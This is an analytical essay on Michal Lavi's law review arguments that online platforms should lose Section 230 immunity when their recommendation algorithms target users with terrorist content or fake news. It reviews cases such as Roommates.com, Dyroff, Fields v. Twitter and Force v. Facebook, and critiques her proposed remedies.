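# Michal Lavi on Platform Liability for Recommendation Algorithms

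## Section 230 and the terrorism lawsuits before 2020

Michal Lavi is an Israeli legal scholar who writes about the liability of online platforms. She uses the term "intermediaries" for companies such as Facebook or YouTube that host other people's content. In two law review articles, she argues that such a company should not have complete immunity when its own software directs unlawful or harmful material at particular users. "Do Platforms Kill?" (Harvard Journal of Law and Public Policy, 2020) deals with terrorist content, and "Targeting Exceptions" (Fordham Intellectual Property, Media and Entertainment Law Journal, 2021) uses fake news as its test case. Both concern algorithmic targeting, a platform's automated choice of which posts, contacts or advertisements to show a user, based on data about that user.

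By the time the first article came out, victims of terrorist attacks and their families had brought a series of suits against social media companies in American courts, and judges had dismissed most of them at the outset. The main obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under its central sentence, subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat the provider of an "interactive computer service", a term that covers ordinary websites, as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided.

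Judge Alex Kozinski described the origin of Section 230 in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In 1991 a court rejected a libel claim against the online service CompuServe because it had no chance to review the text before it was posted. In 1995 a New York court held CompuServe's rival Prodigy responsible for a libel on one of its financial message boards. Prodigy was receiving more than 60,000 postings a day, but the court reasoned that by deleting some for bad taste, it had made itself a publisher of the rest. Under those two rulings, a company that ignored its message boards faced less legal risk than one that tried to police them. Congress wanted to end that, and in subsection (c)(2) it also protected the good-faith removal of objectionable material.

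Courts soon gave (c)(1) a much wider reach than the Prodigy problem required. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court reasoned that a service facing liability for every message might severely restrict what people could post. Most other appeals courts followed. In *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), the main terrorism case, the Second Circuit set out three conditions for protection. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. A judge can apply this test to the complaint alone, before the plaintiff has seen any internal documents. In the cases below, the judges took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decided whether the suit could go on, so the cases contain almost no evidence about how any recommendation system worked.

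A platform can fail the third condition because the statute defines an "information content provider" as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that helps to develop a user's post is therefore also a provider of that post and has no immunity for it, although it may remain immune for everything else on the same page. Congress did not define "development".

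### When a platform helps to develop content

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. Before users could search or post, the site required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then to state their roommate preferences on the same three points. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the company was a housing broker doing online what brokers cannot legally do in person.

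Kozinski, writing for the majority of an enlarged panel, examined the site feature by feature. The company had written the questions, so they were its own content, and Section 230 did not protect them. Users supplied the answers on the profile pages, but the company was a co-developer of those answers because it required them and wrote the menu of options. The search engine and notification emails were also unprotected, because the company used the compulsory answers in both to determine who would hear about which room. For example, a man who had ticked "Gay male" got no email about a room whose owner would accept only straight men, straight women and lesbians, and a parent did not hear of rooms marked "no children".

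The profile form also had an open box headed "Additional Comments", and the company kept its immunity for what users wrote there. Some comments were worse than anything in the menus (one subscriber wanted no "black muslims"). But the company published them as written, did not tell users what to write, and could have found the unlawful ones only by reading them all.

This produced the test that later courts use. A site develops content by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", and supplying "neutral tools" does not meet that test, even if people use the tools for unlawful ends. In Kozinski's examples, a general search engine is not a developer when someone types in "white roommate". An editor who corrects spelling keeps the immunity, but one who deletes the word "not" from "did not steal the artwork" loses it because the edit creates the libel. Kozinski added that close cases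 should be decided in the website's favor, or lawyers would wear such companies down with "ten thousand duck-bites".

The notification emails resemble an early recommendation system, but the ruling against them was narrow. They lost immunity because the site selected recipients by a criterion that, on the plaintiffs' account, housing law forbids. Few sites are built this way. As the privacy group EPIC has pointed out, platforms more typically use tools that work the same way whether or not the content is legal. The Ninth Circuit itself later stressed that the 2008 opinion decided only immunity, not whether Roommates.com had broken the law. Three judges still thought the opinion went too far. Writing for them, Judge Margaret McKeown called searching and sorting the heart of what such services do and complained that the majority had left the services no bright lines.

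Eleven years later the same court considered a system much closer to a modern feed. Experience Project was a social network where people posted anonymously in groups with names like "I like dogs" and "I Love Heroin". Its software analysed their posts and recommended other groups. Wesley Greer, who had become addicted to opioids after a sports injury, asked in a heroin group where to buy the drug in Jacksonville. The site emailed him when a dealer posted there. Greer bought heroin from the dealer on August 18, 2015 and died the next day because it contained fentanyl. His mother sued the site's operator, arguing that its software had steered him to the drug groups and the dealer.

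Greer's mother lost in *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc.* (2019). Judge Dorothy Nelson held that recommendations and notifications are tools for passing on what other people say and "are not content in and of themselves". Greer himself chose to write that he wanted heroin, in something like the blank box in Roommates.com. Nelson also rejected the mother's separate claim that the site should have warned him. She wrote that the features worked the same way in every group, so they had not made his position worse.

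That reasoning depends on the software being "neutral". According to the complaint, the software analyzed what users wrote to infer their intentions and emotional state. It was neutral in that it treated heroin the same way as other topics, such as dogs. *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group, Inc*, a note in the Golden Gate University Law Review, approves of the result but faults the court for never defining "content-neutral". Lavi thinks the case resembled the Roommates.com emails and could have gone the other way.

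### The Anti-Terrorism Act and the problem of cause

Greer's mother relied on state law, but the terrorism plaintiffs had a federal statute that seemed to suit their purpose better. Two of its provisions define crimes. Section 2339A of title 18 of the US Code forbids giving "material support or resources" to someone while knowing or intending that they will serve a terrorist offence. Section 2339B forbids support to a group that the State Department has designated as a foreign terrorist organization. Lavi explains that under 2339B it is enough for the supporter to know of the designation or that the group engages in terrorism, even without intending to further an attack. Support can be money, services, personnel or expert advice. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the ban against plaintiffs who wanted to train two such groups in international law and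 negotiation.

Victims cannot sue under those two sections, but Section 2333 lets US nationals claim three times their damages, plus attorney's fees, for an injury "by reason of an act of international terrorism". In 2016 Congress widened it with the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act, which allows claims against anyone who aids and abets, or conspires with, the person who commits the act. Plaintiffs had mostly used Section 2333 against banks and charities, but after the Islamic State (ISIS) attacks of the mid-2010s they began using it against social media companies.

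*Fields v. Twitter*, one of the first of these suits, arose from an attack in November 2015, when a Jordanian police captain shot and killed two government contractors on a base in Jordan. ISIS claimed responsibility. The men's families sued Twitter for giving ISIS accounts and a messaging service, which they said had helped it attract more than 30,000 foreign recruits. The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. Judge Milan Smith (2018) upheld the dismissal on appeal based on the words "by reason of" in the Anti-Terrorism Act, and the panel did not rule on Section 230.

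The reason was proximate cause, the requirement that an injury be connected closely enough to what the defendant did. The families argued that foreseeability was enough, and that Twitter's help was a substantial factor in a chain of events that led to the deaths. According to an analysis on Lawfare, the court rejected this argument because the terrorism statute shares the phrase "by reason of" with the federal racketeering statute, where courts had read it to require a direct link, and the panel saw the same risks in terrorism cases. The families therefore had to show "at least some direct relationship" between their injuries and Twitter's acts, as Courthouse News quoted Smith, but they had not tied the attack to anything Twitter did for ISIS. The judges observed that modern life depends on communication services and that supplying them to terrorists could be expected to cause "ripples of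 harm". *Twitter Not Liable for ISIS Use of Site*, a law journal post, identifies this phrase as the root of their worry about assessing damages.

This obstacle is harder than immunity in one respect, because the families in *Fields* would still lose if Congress repealed Section 230. But the standard differs among appeals courts. Lavi reports that the Seventh Circuit, in the Midwest, requires only a substantial probability that the support contributed to an attack, while the Second Circuit, which covers New York, asks whether the attack was a foreseeable result. Her 2020 argument includes her own solution, which is to award part of the damages according to probability. The digital rights group EFF, which wanted platforms to win on immunity, called *Fields* a missed opportunity, because a clear ruling on Section 230 would probably have ended similar suits then in other courts.

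### Force v. Facebook

The Second Circuit issued that ruling on July 31, 2019. The plaintiffs were victims of five Hamas attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2016, or relatives of victims. A Hamas operative kidnapped Yaakov Naftali Fraenkel, a teenager, on his way home from school and shot him. Another drove a car into a crowd at a Jerusalem train station and killed Chaya Zissel Braun, who was three months old. Richard Lakin died after attackers shot and stabbed him on a bus. A man stabbed Taylor Force, a graduate student, to death on the Jaffa boardwalk. Menachem Mendel Rivkin survived a knife wound in the neck.

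Hamas leaders and spokesmen had openly maintained Facebook pages despite the company's rules, and the attackers had allegedly seen Hamas's posts. The connection between the posts and the attacks varied. Before Braun was killed, Hamas posts had urged people to ram cars into crowds at light rail stations. Before Fraenkel was killed, they had called for the kidnapping of soldiers, though he was not a soldier. The complaint cited no specific post in connection with the attack on Force.

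Some plaintiffs' claims were that Facebook gave Hamas a forum and did not take its pages down. Those claims were hopeless under existing case law. The new argument was about what the plaintiffs called matchmaking. Facebook's software filled each user's newsfeed with what was likely to interest them, suggested groups and events, and proposed new "friends" based on shared groups, location, language and mutual contacts. The plaintiffs said this had carried Hamas's message to people who had never looked for it. They argued that this was more than publishing and that it also amounted to developing the content.

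Judge Christopher Droney, writing for the two-judge majority, rejected both points. He wrote that publishers have always matched readers with material. Putting an item on a homepage recommends it, and websites had long chosen what to show users based on their location or language. Facebook's algorithms might produce more and closer matches, but withdrawing immunity from publishers who had become "especially adept" at publishing would turn Section 230 "upside down". He also found nothing in the statute to suggest that an editorial choice stops being one when software makes it.

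The court also found that Facebook had not helped develop Hamas's posts. Facebook had not edited them or suggested edits, and it required only basic contact details from users. Its software matched posts to people by factors that applied equally to "soccer, Picasso, or plumbers", and the court considered making a post more visible to be part of publishing. A footnote leaves a little room for a different result, noting that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that Facebook boosted pro-terrorist posts primarily because of their subject. The plaintiffs' brief did say the algorithms were "designed to radicalize", but the court treated that argument as waived because they had not developed it or included it in their complaints.

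The plaintiffs also argued that their suit fell within Section 230's exception for the enforcement of federal criminal statutes, because material support for terrorism is a crime. All three judges agreed that the exception covers prosecutions but not private suits for damages. They also found no sign that Congress had implicitly narrowed Section 230 when it expanded the Anti-Terrorism Act in 2016. Because the majority in *Force* decided the case on immunity, it did not rule on causation or on whether Facebook had assisted Hamas within the meaning of the Act. *Fields* had been decided on causation, without a ruling on immunity.

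Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. Suppose, he wrote, that an acquaintance reads everything you have ever published, telephones to say that you would get along with a certain other author, and sends you her photograph, her contact details and links to her work. He rings three more times that week with more names. He may be a matchmaker, but nobody would call him the publisher of those authors' books. (The majority replied that a man with a telephone is not an interactive computer service, which is true and rather misses the point of the comparison.)

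Katzmann argued that Section 230 protects a company from being treated as *the* publisher of *another's* information, but doesn't protect everything that publishing companies do. He gave two reasons why friend, group and event suggestions fall outside it. First, each suggestion conveys Facebook's own message that it thinks a particular user will like what is suggested. Second, the suggestions together create real social networks, which is different from editing. He reasoned that Facebook could avoid supporting terrorism in this way without monitoring or deleting any posts. It could turn the suggestions off, or change them so that they stopped introducing terrorists to one another. He cited two researchers who had studied ISIS supporters on Facebook, one of whom befriended a single pro-ISIS account and received dozens more as suggested friends.

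Katzmann's dissent is narrower than its reputation suggests. In a footnote, he kept immunity for the newsfeed, third-party advertising and, as far as the complaint described it, video recommendation. Much of what Lavi means by algorithmic targeting would have stayed protected even if Katzmann's view had prevailed. He also thought terrorism claims unusual because they rest on providing services to a group, whereas a libel claim attacks publication itself, however well targeted. His first reason may also apply to the newsfeed, which he wanted to exclude, since a platform that ranks one post above a thousand others is also telling the user "you will like this". Only his second reason, that friend suggestions build networks, clearly separates them from the feed. Katzmann conceded that these plaintiffs might never have been able to show that the suggestions played a part in the attacks.

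Katzmann supported his reading with the statute's history, arguing that both houses of Congress were trying to keep indecent material away from children. The Senate wanted penalties and federal regulation, while the House sponsors, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wanted to free companies and parents to do the filtering and to override the Prodigy ruling. He admitted that the statute's wording went much further ("Congress grabbed a bazooka"), but took the history as a reason not to stretch that wording again. The majority responded by citing the text, in which Congress praised the internet as a forum for political discourse and said that it had flourished with little regulation. Lavi cites the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff's book on the provision, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), for the view that Section 230 reflects a strong American preference for free speech over other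 values, which also fits poorly with an account centred on children. Katzmann did acknowledge that Congress wanted a free market online as well. The dispute is over how much weight courts should give that aim when they apply the statute to a technology that nobody in 1996 had in mind.

The dissenting judge thought Congress should decide the matter, whatever the history showed, and invited it to reconsider Section 230. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Second Circuit Issues Powerful Section 230 Win to Facebook*, found the majority's rebuttal persuasive and thought the dissent might "quietly fade into oblivion". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 18, 2020, according to SCOTUSblog's *Force v. Facebook Inc* page. It did not take up the question of recommendations until *Gonzalez v. Google*.

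## 2020: The argument of "Do Platforms Kill?"

When Lavi wrote "Do Platforms Kill?", the *Force* plaintiffs were still waiting to hear whether the Supreme Court would take their case. She thought the law should distinguish between hosting a Hamas page, ignoring complaints about it, and running software that recommends it to sympathetic strangers, and that judges had failed to do so. She argued that a company's liability should depend on how much it contributes to spreading the material.

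### Three roles for platforms

Basic intermediation covers hosting posts, providing tools such as hashtags, and sharing advertising revenue with the people who post. Terrorists use all of these services. ISIS sent more than 14,000 messages threatening Americans under two hashtags, and recruiters attached their messages to popular hashtags about events like the World Cup. But a platform offers these services to everyone on the same terms.

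Moderation means enforcing the platform's rules by removing posts and accounts. Lavi thinks platforms do this inconsistently. Facebook at first refused to take down a page called "Stab Israelis", although its rules barred such calls to violence. It took the page down after an Israeli newspaper reported the refusal.

In algorithmic targeting, the company chooses what each user sees, often without the user asking for it. Lavi cites the researcher Ysabel Gerrard, who followed terms related to eating disorders and then received recommendations for posts and accounts that promoted the disorders. A platform can therefore recommend the same kind of content it bans. Lavi largely assumes that recommendations also push people towards terrorism, a claim researchers have since disputed.

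Lavi tests each role against free speech, efficiency and corrective justice, Aristotle's idea that someone who wrongfully harms another must make good the loss. On corrective justice she follows the legal theorist George Fletcher, who argues that people owe compensation if they impose a much greater risk on others than others impose on them, but not for the ordinary background risks that everyone has to put up with.

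Lavi treats hosting as a background risk because the company does nothing special for terrorists. Liability for hosting would also harm free speech, in Lavi's view. A company liable for every post would delete anything doubtful (collateral censorship) and might drop features that help people find lawful information. Lavi therefore adds no duties for hosting, even if revenue sharing sends a little money to a terrorist group, which is surprising because money is the classic form of material support.

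A platform's responsibility changes once it knows about a particular piece of incitement. Moderation is part of its business, so leaving the post up is its own decision and imposes a risk on victims who imposed no comparable risk in return. Requiring actual knowledge also limits the harm to free speech, because the platform does not have to search everything its users write. Lavi is less confident that removal achieves much, and argues only that it makes the material harder to find. One pro-ISIS group had 335 Twitter accounts, and when @TurMedia333 disappeared it opened @TurMedia334.

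Lavi's case for liability is strongest for targeting, because the company itself makes the recommendation and can change the system in advance. Not recommending a post also restricts speech less than deleting it, because anyone who looks for the post can still find it. She also makes an efficiency argument that the law should put the cost of harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The attacker is often dead and the author of the propaganda is often anonymous or abroad, while the platform controls the software. YouTube had already announced in 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline" content.

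Lavi concedes that it is unclear whether liability would be efficient overall, since it could also make useful recommendations worse and discourage new products. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) is firmer, arguing that economics no longer justifies broad immunity because many harms fall on people outside the platform, many wrongdoers cannot pay, platforms earn money from engagement, and they can now use AI to monitor content.

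Platforms can answer that recommendations are their own speech and that the First Amendment protects them. Lavi replies that they cannot claim to be speakers when they want constitutional protection and mere navigation tools when somebody sues them in tort. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Congress passed Section 230 to protect companies that edit, as Prodigy had done. A company can consistently say that it exercises editorial judgment and that the statute still forbids courts to treat it as the publisher of other people's posts. Lavi's objection is stronger against the "neutral tools" defence, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the software expresses the company's own views.

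### Two routes past Section 230

Lavi's first route to liability requires no new legislation. Courts could hold that a platform helps to develop content when its software selects it for a particular user, because the selection changes the content's context and how much weight the user gives it. She compares recommendations to the Roommates.com emails, which told users only about rooms that matched their profiles.

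Lavi has to distinguish *Daniel v. Armslist*, a 2019 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision about a website where a killer had illegally bought a gun. The court held that the site's features were neutral tools because people could use them for lawful or unlawful sales. Lavi argues that a recommendation system is different because the software makes its own inferences about users, who may have made no choice at all. A susceptible person might receive only unlawful recommendations.

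That distinguishes the system from a search box, but it does not make it much like Roommates.com. A video site that predicts what someone will watch neither forces users to answer questions nor sorts them by a criterion the law forbids. Lavi's statement that courts could withdraw immunity "by interpretation even today" was optimistic in 2020, because two federal appeals courts had refused to do so a few months earlier, in *Dyroff* and *Force*.

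Her other route is for Congress to amend the law. She starts from a 2017 proposal by the law professor Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, the founder of Lawfare, under which a platform would have immunity only if it took reasonable steps against unlawful uses of its service. Plaintiffs would still have to prove their case against a platform that lost immunity. Lavi calls the proposal a good start but objects that it does not say clearly enough which content is unlawful.

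Vague standards can cause collateral censorship. The title of Armijo's (2020) conference paper on Section 230 reform and automated moderation, *Reasonableness as Censorship*, expresses this concern. Lavi similarly notes that businesses unsure of their liability adopt stricter rules than a clear law would require. In *How to Fix Section 230*, Citron (2023) later called for Congress to spell out what "reasonable steps" are, and limited the duty to intimate privacy violations, cyberstalking and cyber harassment. Lavi and Citron both came to prefer specified duties, but Citron's do not cover terrorist content.

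### Causation and full damages

Lavi regards proximate cause as a greater obstacle to these suits than Section 230. The families in *Fields* lost on that issue.

Lavi does not want courts to relax the requirement. Some appeals courts adopted looser standards in cases about donors and banks, which deal directly with a terrorist group, whereas a social network serves everyone. She also rejects two analogies from ordinary tort law. A therapist may have a duty to protect someone a patient threatens, but the therapist knows the patient and can identify the victim. A landlord may have to protect tenants from foreseeable crime, but only on the landlord's own premises. A platform seldom knows of a specific plan, and the attack happens somewhere else. Without a strict test, she argues, platforms would be responsible for every inciting post they failed to remove before an attack.

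Lavi would therefore allow full damages only in "extremely rare cases". The post must promote imminent lawless action, the platform must actually know about it and fail to remove and report it, and the attack must then take place. Her example is a post that gives the date and place of an intended attack. If the attacker did not write the post, the plaintiff must also prove that the attacker saw it and that it called for that specific act.

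Few of the plaintiffs in the earlier cases could meet these conditions. The family of Chaya Zissel Braun comes closest, because Hamas posts had called for that kind of attack. The family would still have to prove that Facebook knew of the posts, that the driver had seen them, and that they called for imminent violence rather than violence in general. The family of Taylor Force, whose complaint linked no specific post to his death, would get nothing under this rule.

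### Removal after notice

Lavi's remaining proposals are meant to give platforms a reason to act in the many cases where plaintiffs cannot recover full damages. For moderation, she borrows notice and takedown from copyright law. A platform would keep its immunity if it quickly removed unprotected terrorist speech and the accounts of members of designated terrorist groups once it had actual knowledge of them. That knowledge could come from users, civil society groups or government agencies. A platform that left the material up would lose its immunity but would not automatically be liable.

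Lavi's argument depends heavily on which speech counts as unprotected. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Much propaganda urges violence at no particular time, so it remains protected under this test. Lavi keeps the imminence requirement for full damages but drops it for removal, where it would be enough that the speech encouraged lawless action and caused a "substantial likelihood of a high level of harm", wording she takes from a law review note by Zachary Leibowitz. She also treats posts that recruit or indoctrinate people for a designated group as unprotected.

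This undermines her assurance that the duty reaches only unprotected speech. A general call to violence that *Brandenburg* protects remains protected even when the remedy is removal instead of damages. Lavi expects the rule to survive even if it catches some protected speech, because public safety is a compelling interest and platforms would have to act only on notice. She could add that the Constitution does not require Congress to give platforms Section 230 immunity. But if a platform gave up its immunity and a victim sued over a protected post, the First Amendment would still be a defence. The rule would then put little legal pressure on platforms to remove the posts that she dropped the imminence requirement to reach.

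The other difficulty is collateral censorship. A platform that receives a complaint knows that somebody objects to a post, but not whether the post is unlawful, and Lavi cites a report that Facebook's moderators often had ten seconds to decide. She also writes that when Facebook adopted the State Department's list of terrorist organizations, which includes the Kurdish group PKK, it failed to separate PKK propaganda from ordinary posts about Kurds and their culture. She replies that platforms lose users and advertising revenue if they delete too much. That may restrain mass deletion, but it is a weak protection for any one post, because the revenue from a single disputed post is tiny compared with the cost of a lawsuit over a death.

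### Safety by design

Lavi wants platforms to follow safety by design, a duty of care to build recommendation systems that avoid targeting users with unprotected speech or introducing them to members of designated groups. The default standard would be negligence, so a platform would be liable for a bad recommendation only if it had failed to take reasonable care. Since outsiders cannot easily see what a platform recommends to other people, she suggests that regulators fund independent researchers to test the systems and that the law protect employees who disclose faults.

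Lavi treats this as a form of product liability. In *Circumventing Section 230*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Duffield (2021) sees product liability suits against platforms as a threat to online speech, since Section 230 places liability for a post on the person who created it. Lavi would answer that the duty she proposes covers the recommendation, not the post. But the duty still depends on what the post says, which raises First Amendment issues. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, an essay by a former Google lawyer, many models for regulating amplification face serious constitutional hurdles, but a few that pursue content-neutral goals such as privacy or competition are more promising.

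Filtering out incitement is also difficult in practice. Lavi says designers can block recommendations that contain "specific words or connections", and points out that Apple built Siri to avoid certain subjects. Avoiding a subject is fairly easy, but a filter that blocked every mention of ISIS would also block news reports, history lectures and videos made to talk people out of joining. Software needs context to distinguish incitement from reporting, and Lavi herself says that the tools of 2020 handled context badly. She wants people to check the software's moderation decisions, but they could hardly check recommendations that a system makes constantly and differently for each user.

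A filter on contacts is easier to build for official accounts, because the State Department publishes its list, which then had 61 groups. It would miss sympathizers who do not declare membership. It would also miss many of the white supremacists whom Lavi discusses alongside ISIS, since the list covers only foreign organizations. Lavi replies that liability would push companies to develop more accurate systems, and that some loss of accuracy is worth accepting to prevent attacks. Better AI has made the first claim more plausible than it was in 2020. But whether a post is likely to cause serious harm depends partly on who is reading it and what they are planning, which its words may not reveal.

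### The safe haven

Because negligence is an uncertain standard, Lavi would let general-purpose platforms opt into a programme with more definite rules. Sites devoted to incitement could not join. A member would have four obligations:

- to build safety technology and industry best practices into its recommendation software, with industry and government experts reviewing the standards every year;
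- to limit learning systems in advance so that they cannot make unlawful recommendations, or else to monitor them in use and correct them when they go wrong;
- to provide an effective way for individuals and civil society groups to report unlawful recommendations;
- to give regulators transparency reports explaining how its algorithms select content.

In return, the member would be exempt from civil and criminal liability based on fault. It would remain liable for knowingly targeting users with unprotected speech, and for knowingly failing to fix code that produces inciting recommendations. For example, the safe haven would not protect a platform that let its system keep recommending an ISIS recruitment video after a user reported the recommendation.

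For members of the programme, the rule on recommendations is close to the rule on posts, since liability begins when the platform knows. The programme adds preventive work and reporting to regulators. Courts or Congress would have to narrow Section 230 immunity before the programme could appeal to companies, because a company with complete immunity gains nothing by accepting four new obligations.

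### Loss of chance

Most victims would still be unable to prove that a platform caused an attack. Lavi therefore turns to loss of chance, a doctrine that courts have used mainly in medical malpractice and mass torts. Under the ordinary civil standard, a plaintiff recovers full damages if the probability that the defendant caused the harm is more than 50%, and nothing otherwise. Under loss of chance, the award is the total damage multiplied by the probability of causation, so a plaintiff who shows a 40% probability recovers 40% of the damage.

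For example, if a family suffers $10 million in damages and a court finds a 5% probability that a platform's failure to remove a post caused the attack, the family receives $500,000. Over twenty such cases, the platform would pay $10 million, which equals the damages from the one attack it caused on average. This is why Lavi thinks the doctrine deters efficiently. She also says that it makes platforms pay for the damage they actually caused, but that is true only of the total, because in any single case the platform pays either far less than the damage it caused or for damage it did not cause.

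Lavi limits the remedy to people who have already suffered an attack. In *Cohen v. Facebook*, 20,000 Israelis sued because they feared future attacks, and the court dismissed their claim for lack of standing. She also intends the remedy only for the worst defendants, those that knowingly left unprotected content or recommendations in place after notice.

The 5% is hard to estimate. In a medical case, doctors can compare patients whose cancer was found early with similar patients whose cancer was found late. Nobody has comparable figures for people who did and did not see a particular ISIS video, and almost everyone who sees one never attacks anybody. Lavi gives no method for making the estimate, and small differences in it would greatly change the award. The invented family would receive $100,000 at 1% and $1 million at 10%.

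US courts are also divided about the doctrine, as Lavi acknowledges. She cites state tort decisions from Washington State (1983), which accepted it, and from Ohio (1971) and Arizona (1980), which rejected it, although Ohio's supreme court changed its position in 1996. A 5% chance would not meet the *Fields* test under the Anti-Terrorism Act, so plaintiffs would probably need a claim under state law or a new federal statute.

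### Prosecution and audits

Lavi would also allow criminal prosecution, but only of platforms that knowingly leave up or keep recommending severe and clearly unprotected speech. Penalties could include fines and orders to take down accounts. She would rarely allow injunctions that require blocking software, because of the risk to free speech.

Her last main proposal is the algorithmic impact assessment, a regular safety review by independent auditors and technical experts. It could also apply to platforms outside the safe haven. Her model is the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill in Congress that would have required companies to assess their automated systems for discrimination. She prefers these reviews to a licensing agency like the one that approves drugs, because she thinks such an agency would be expensive and slow. Lavi admits that the reviews would leave much about the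 algorithms obscure and that regulators would still have to work out the guidelines.

Lavi would back the reviews with fines for platforms that neglect their duties. A regulator could impose the fines without proving that a recommendation led to a particular attack. Since she considers causation the main obstacle to private suits, public enforcement may be the more workable part of her scheme, although it would not compensate the families who brought the cases.

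## 2021: "Targeting Exceptions" and the evidence on amplification

Lavi (2021), in *Targeting Exceptions*, takes fake news as the test case instead of terrorism, which changes the legal problem because most fake news is lawful. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having a military medal, and Lavi concludes that the First Amendment protects lies that are not defamatory. Lawsuits over defamatory lies about politicians are also hard to win, because *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) requires public officials to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Removing too much also does more damage to public debate when the target is political lies rather than ISIS propaganda, because the platform will also remove satire and accusations that turn out to be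 true.

One of her examples is a thirty-second advertisement from Trump's 2020 presidential campaign that accused Joe Biden of promising Ukraine money to fire a prosecutor who had investigated a company with ties to Biden's son. CNN refused to air it, but Facebook ran it and rejected the Biden campaign's request to remove it.

The "exceptions" in the title are exceptions to internet exceptionalism, the view that the internet differs from earlier media and that governments should not burden it with traditional laws. The best-known statement of this view is *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which John Perry Barlow, a founder of EFF, wrote in 1996. Lavi sees the same idea as central to Section 230. She wants to keep exceptionalism for some of what platforms do and withdraw it for the rest. She rejects the more drastic proposal to treat platforms as public forums or common carriers,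 because platforms that had to carry all lawful speech would fill up with spam and abuse.

To decide where immunity should end, Lavi asks how far the platform changes a message's context, and whether the platform or the user caused the change. Context includes who appears to be behind the message, how it is presented and who receives it. The audience matters because, in a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person joins an activity once enough others have. "Receptives", who already lean towards a story, need little persuasion to pass it on. Once enough of them have shared it, they can persuade people with no prior view, and eventually some sceptics. Whoever picks the first audience therefore strongly influences how far the story travels.

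### Hosting and moderation

If a Trump supporter posted the Biden video on an ordinary Facebook page, Facebook would be immune from liability for hosting it, as in the 2020 scheme. Its share button would help the video spread, but it does the same for every other post. Lavi would like platforms to add prompts that make people think before they share, but would not require them to.

Facebook would keep its immunity even if someone reported the post and Facebook left it up. In 2020 Lavi wanted platforms to lose their immunity if they knowingly left terrorist incitement online. She doesn't apply that rule to fake news because anyone could report a true but unwelcome story, and a platform afraid of being sued would delete it. She expects commercial pressure, rather than liability, to push platforms to act against some fake news. In 2020, after advertisers withdrew their business, Facebook announced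 that it would label politicians' posts that broke its rules.

She also opposes making immunity depend on "good faith" moderation, arguing that platforms would moderate less to avoid disputes about their motives. President Trump tried to impose this condition by executive order in May 2020, and President Biden revoked the order a year later.

Lavi would require platforms to publish their moderation practices and follow them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could act against those that did not. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the agency already uses it to police privacy policies. The duty is modest, since a platform can satisfy it by publishing lax rules. Facebook, for example, had said openly that it did not fact-check political advertisements, so it broke no promise by running the one about Biden.

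### Recommendations

If Facebook's software puts the supporter's post at the top of other people's feeds, Lavi would ask why. She borrows a distinction from the privacy scholars Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky. A "policy neutral" algorithm ranks content by each user's characteristics, activity and inclinations, without favoring one viewpoint. A "policy directed" algorithm advances the platform's own agenda, such as electing a particular candidate.

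Under her framework, Facebook keeps its immunity if the algorithm is neutral. The post reached those users mainly because of what they had read and liked before, so the link between Facebook's conduct and the harm is weak. She accepts that a platform could recommend fewer falsehoods and approves of YouTube's efforts to do so. But software handles context badly, and she expects a platform threatened with liability to cut political recommendations in general.

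If Facebook had programmed the feed to favour stories against Biden, it would lose its immunity. The recommendation would express the company's own preference, and in her view this makes the company at least partly a developer of the content. She also relies on the legal scholar Felix Wu's argument that immunity guards against collateral censorship of other people's posts, and that a platform promoting its own cause doesn't need immunity to encourage it, because it already has a reason to speak.

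The systems people worry about most fall between Lavi's two categories. She concedes that no ranking is entirely neutral, since even a chronological feed puts recent posts first. A feed built to maximize engagement responds to what users do, which makes it neutral by her definition. But the company chose that goal because engagement is profitable, and it may know that false or enraging posts do well. Lavi's example of a system without content neutrality is Facebook's algorithm. She cites Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, who testified in 2021 that the company knew the algorithm promoted harmful content and held back from countermeasures. But Lavi's later test, which protects recommendations that depend only on users' features, would seem to protect that algorithm.

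The definition could also discourage behaviour Lavi approves of. A platform that demotes conspiracy theories is ranking by its own view of the content, which looks policy directed. If it lost immunity for everything it recommended as a result, it would be safest to stop demoting them, and the law would have recreated the Prodigy problem that Section 230 was meant to solve. A court could avoid this by asking whether the platform's preference had promoted the particular story in the lawsuit, though Lavi does not spell that out.

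Companies also guard their algorithms as trade secrets, so neither the victim nor the judge can tell which kind was used. This makes proof difficult, especially because courts often decide on immunity from the complaint alone.

Lavi considers several ways of opening the "black box" and finds fault with most. Independent researchers would uncover only some of the biased systems. Publishing source code would be useless to people without the expertise to read it. European data protection law gives rights to the person whose data a company processes, but a false story usually harms somebody else. She again rejects licensing and returns to the algorithmic impact assessment, the outside review she proposed in 2020. She now wants the FTC to oversee it. The agency would judge which practices were unfair, and its decisions would become precedents that companies could consult in advance.

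If a review showed that an algorithm was policy directed, the FTC could bring a complaint and obtain an order to stop. A company that disobeyed the order would pay civil penalties. Section 230 would not necessarily block such a case. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court denied immunity to a company whose website sold people's private phone records, because the company had helped develop the material.

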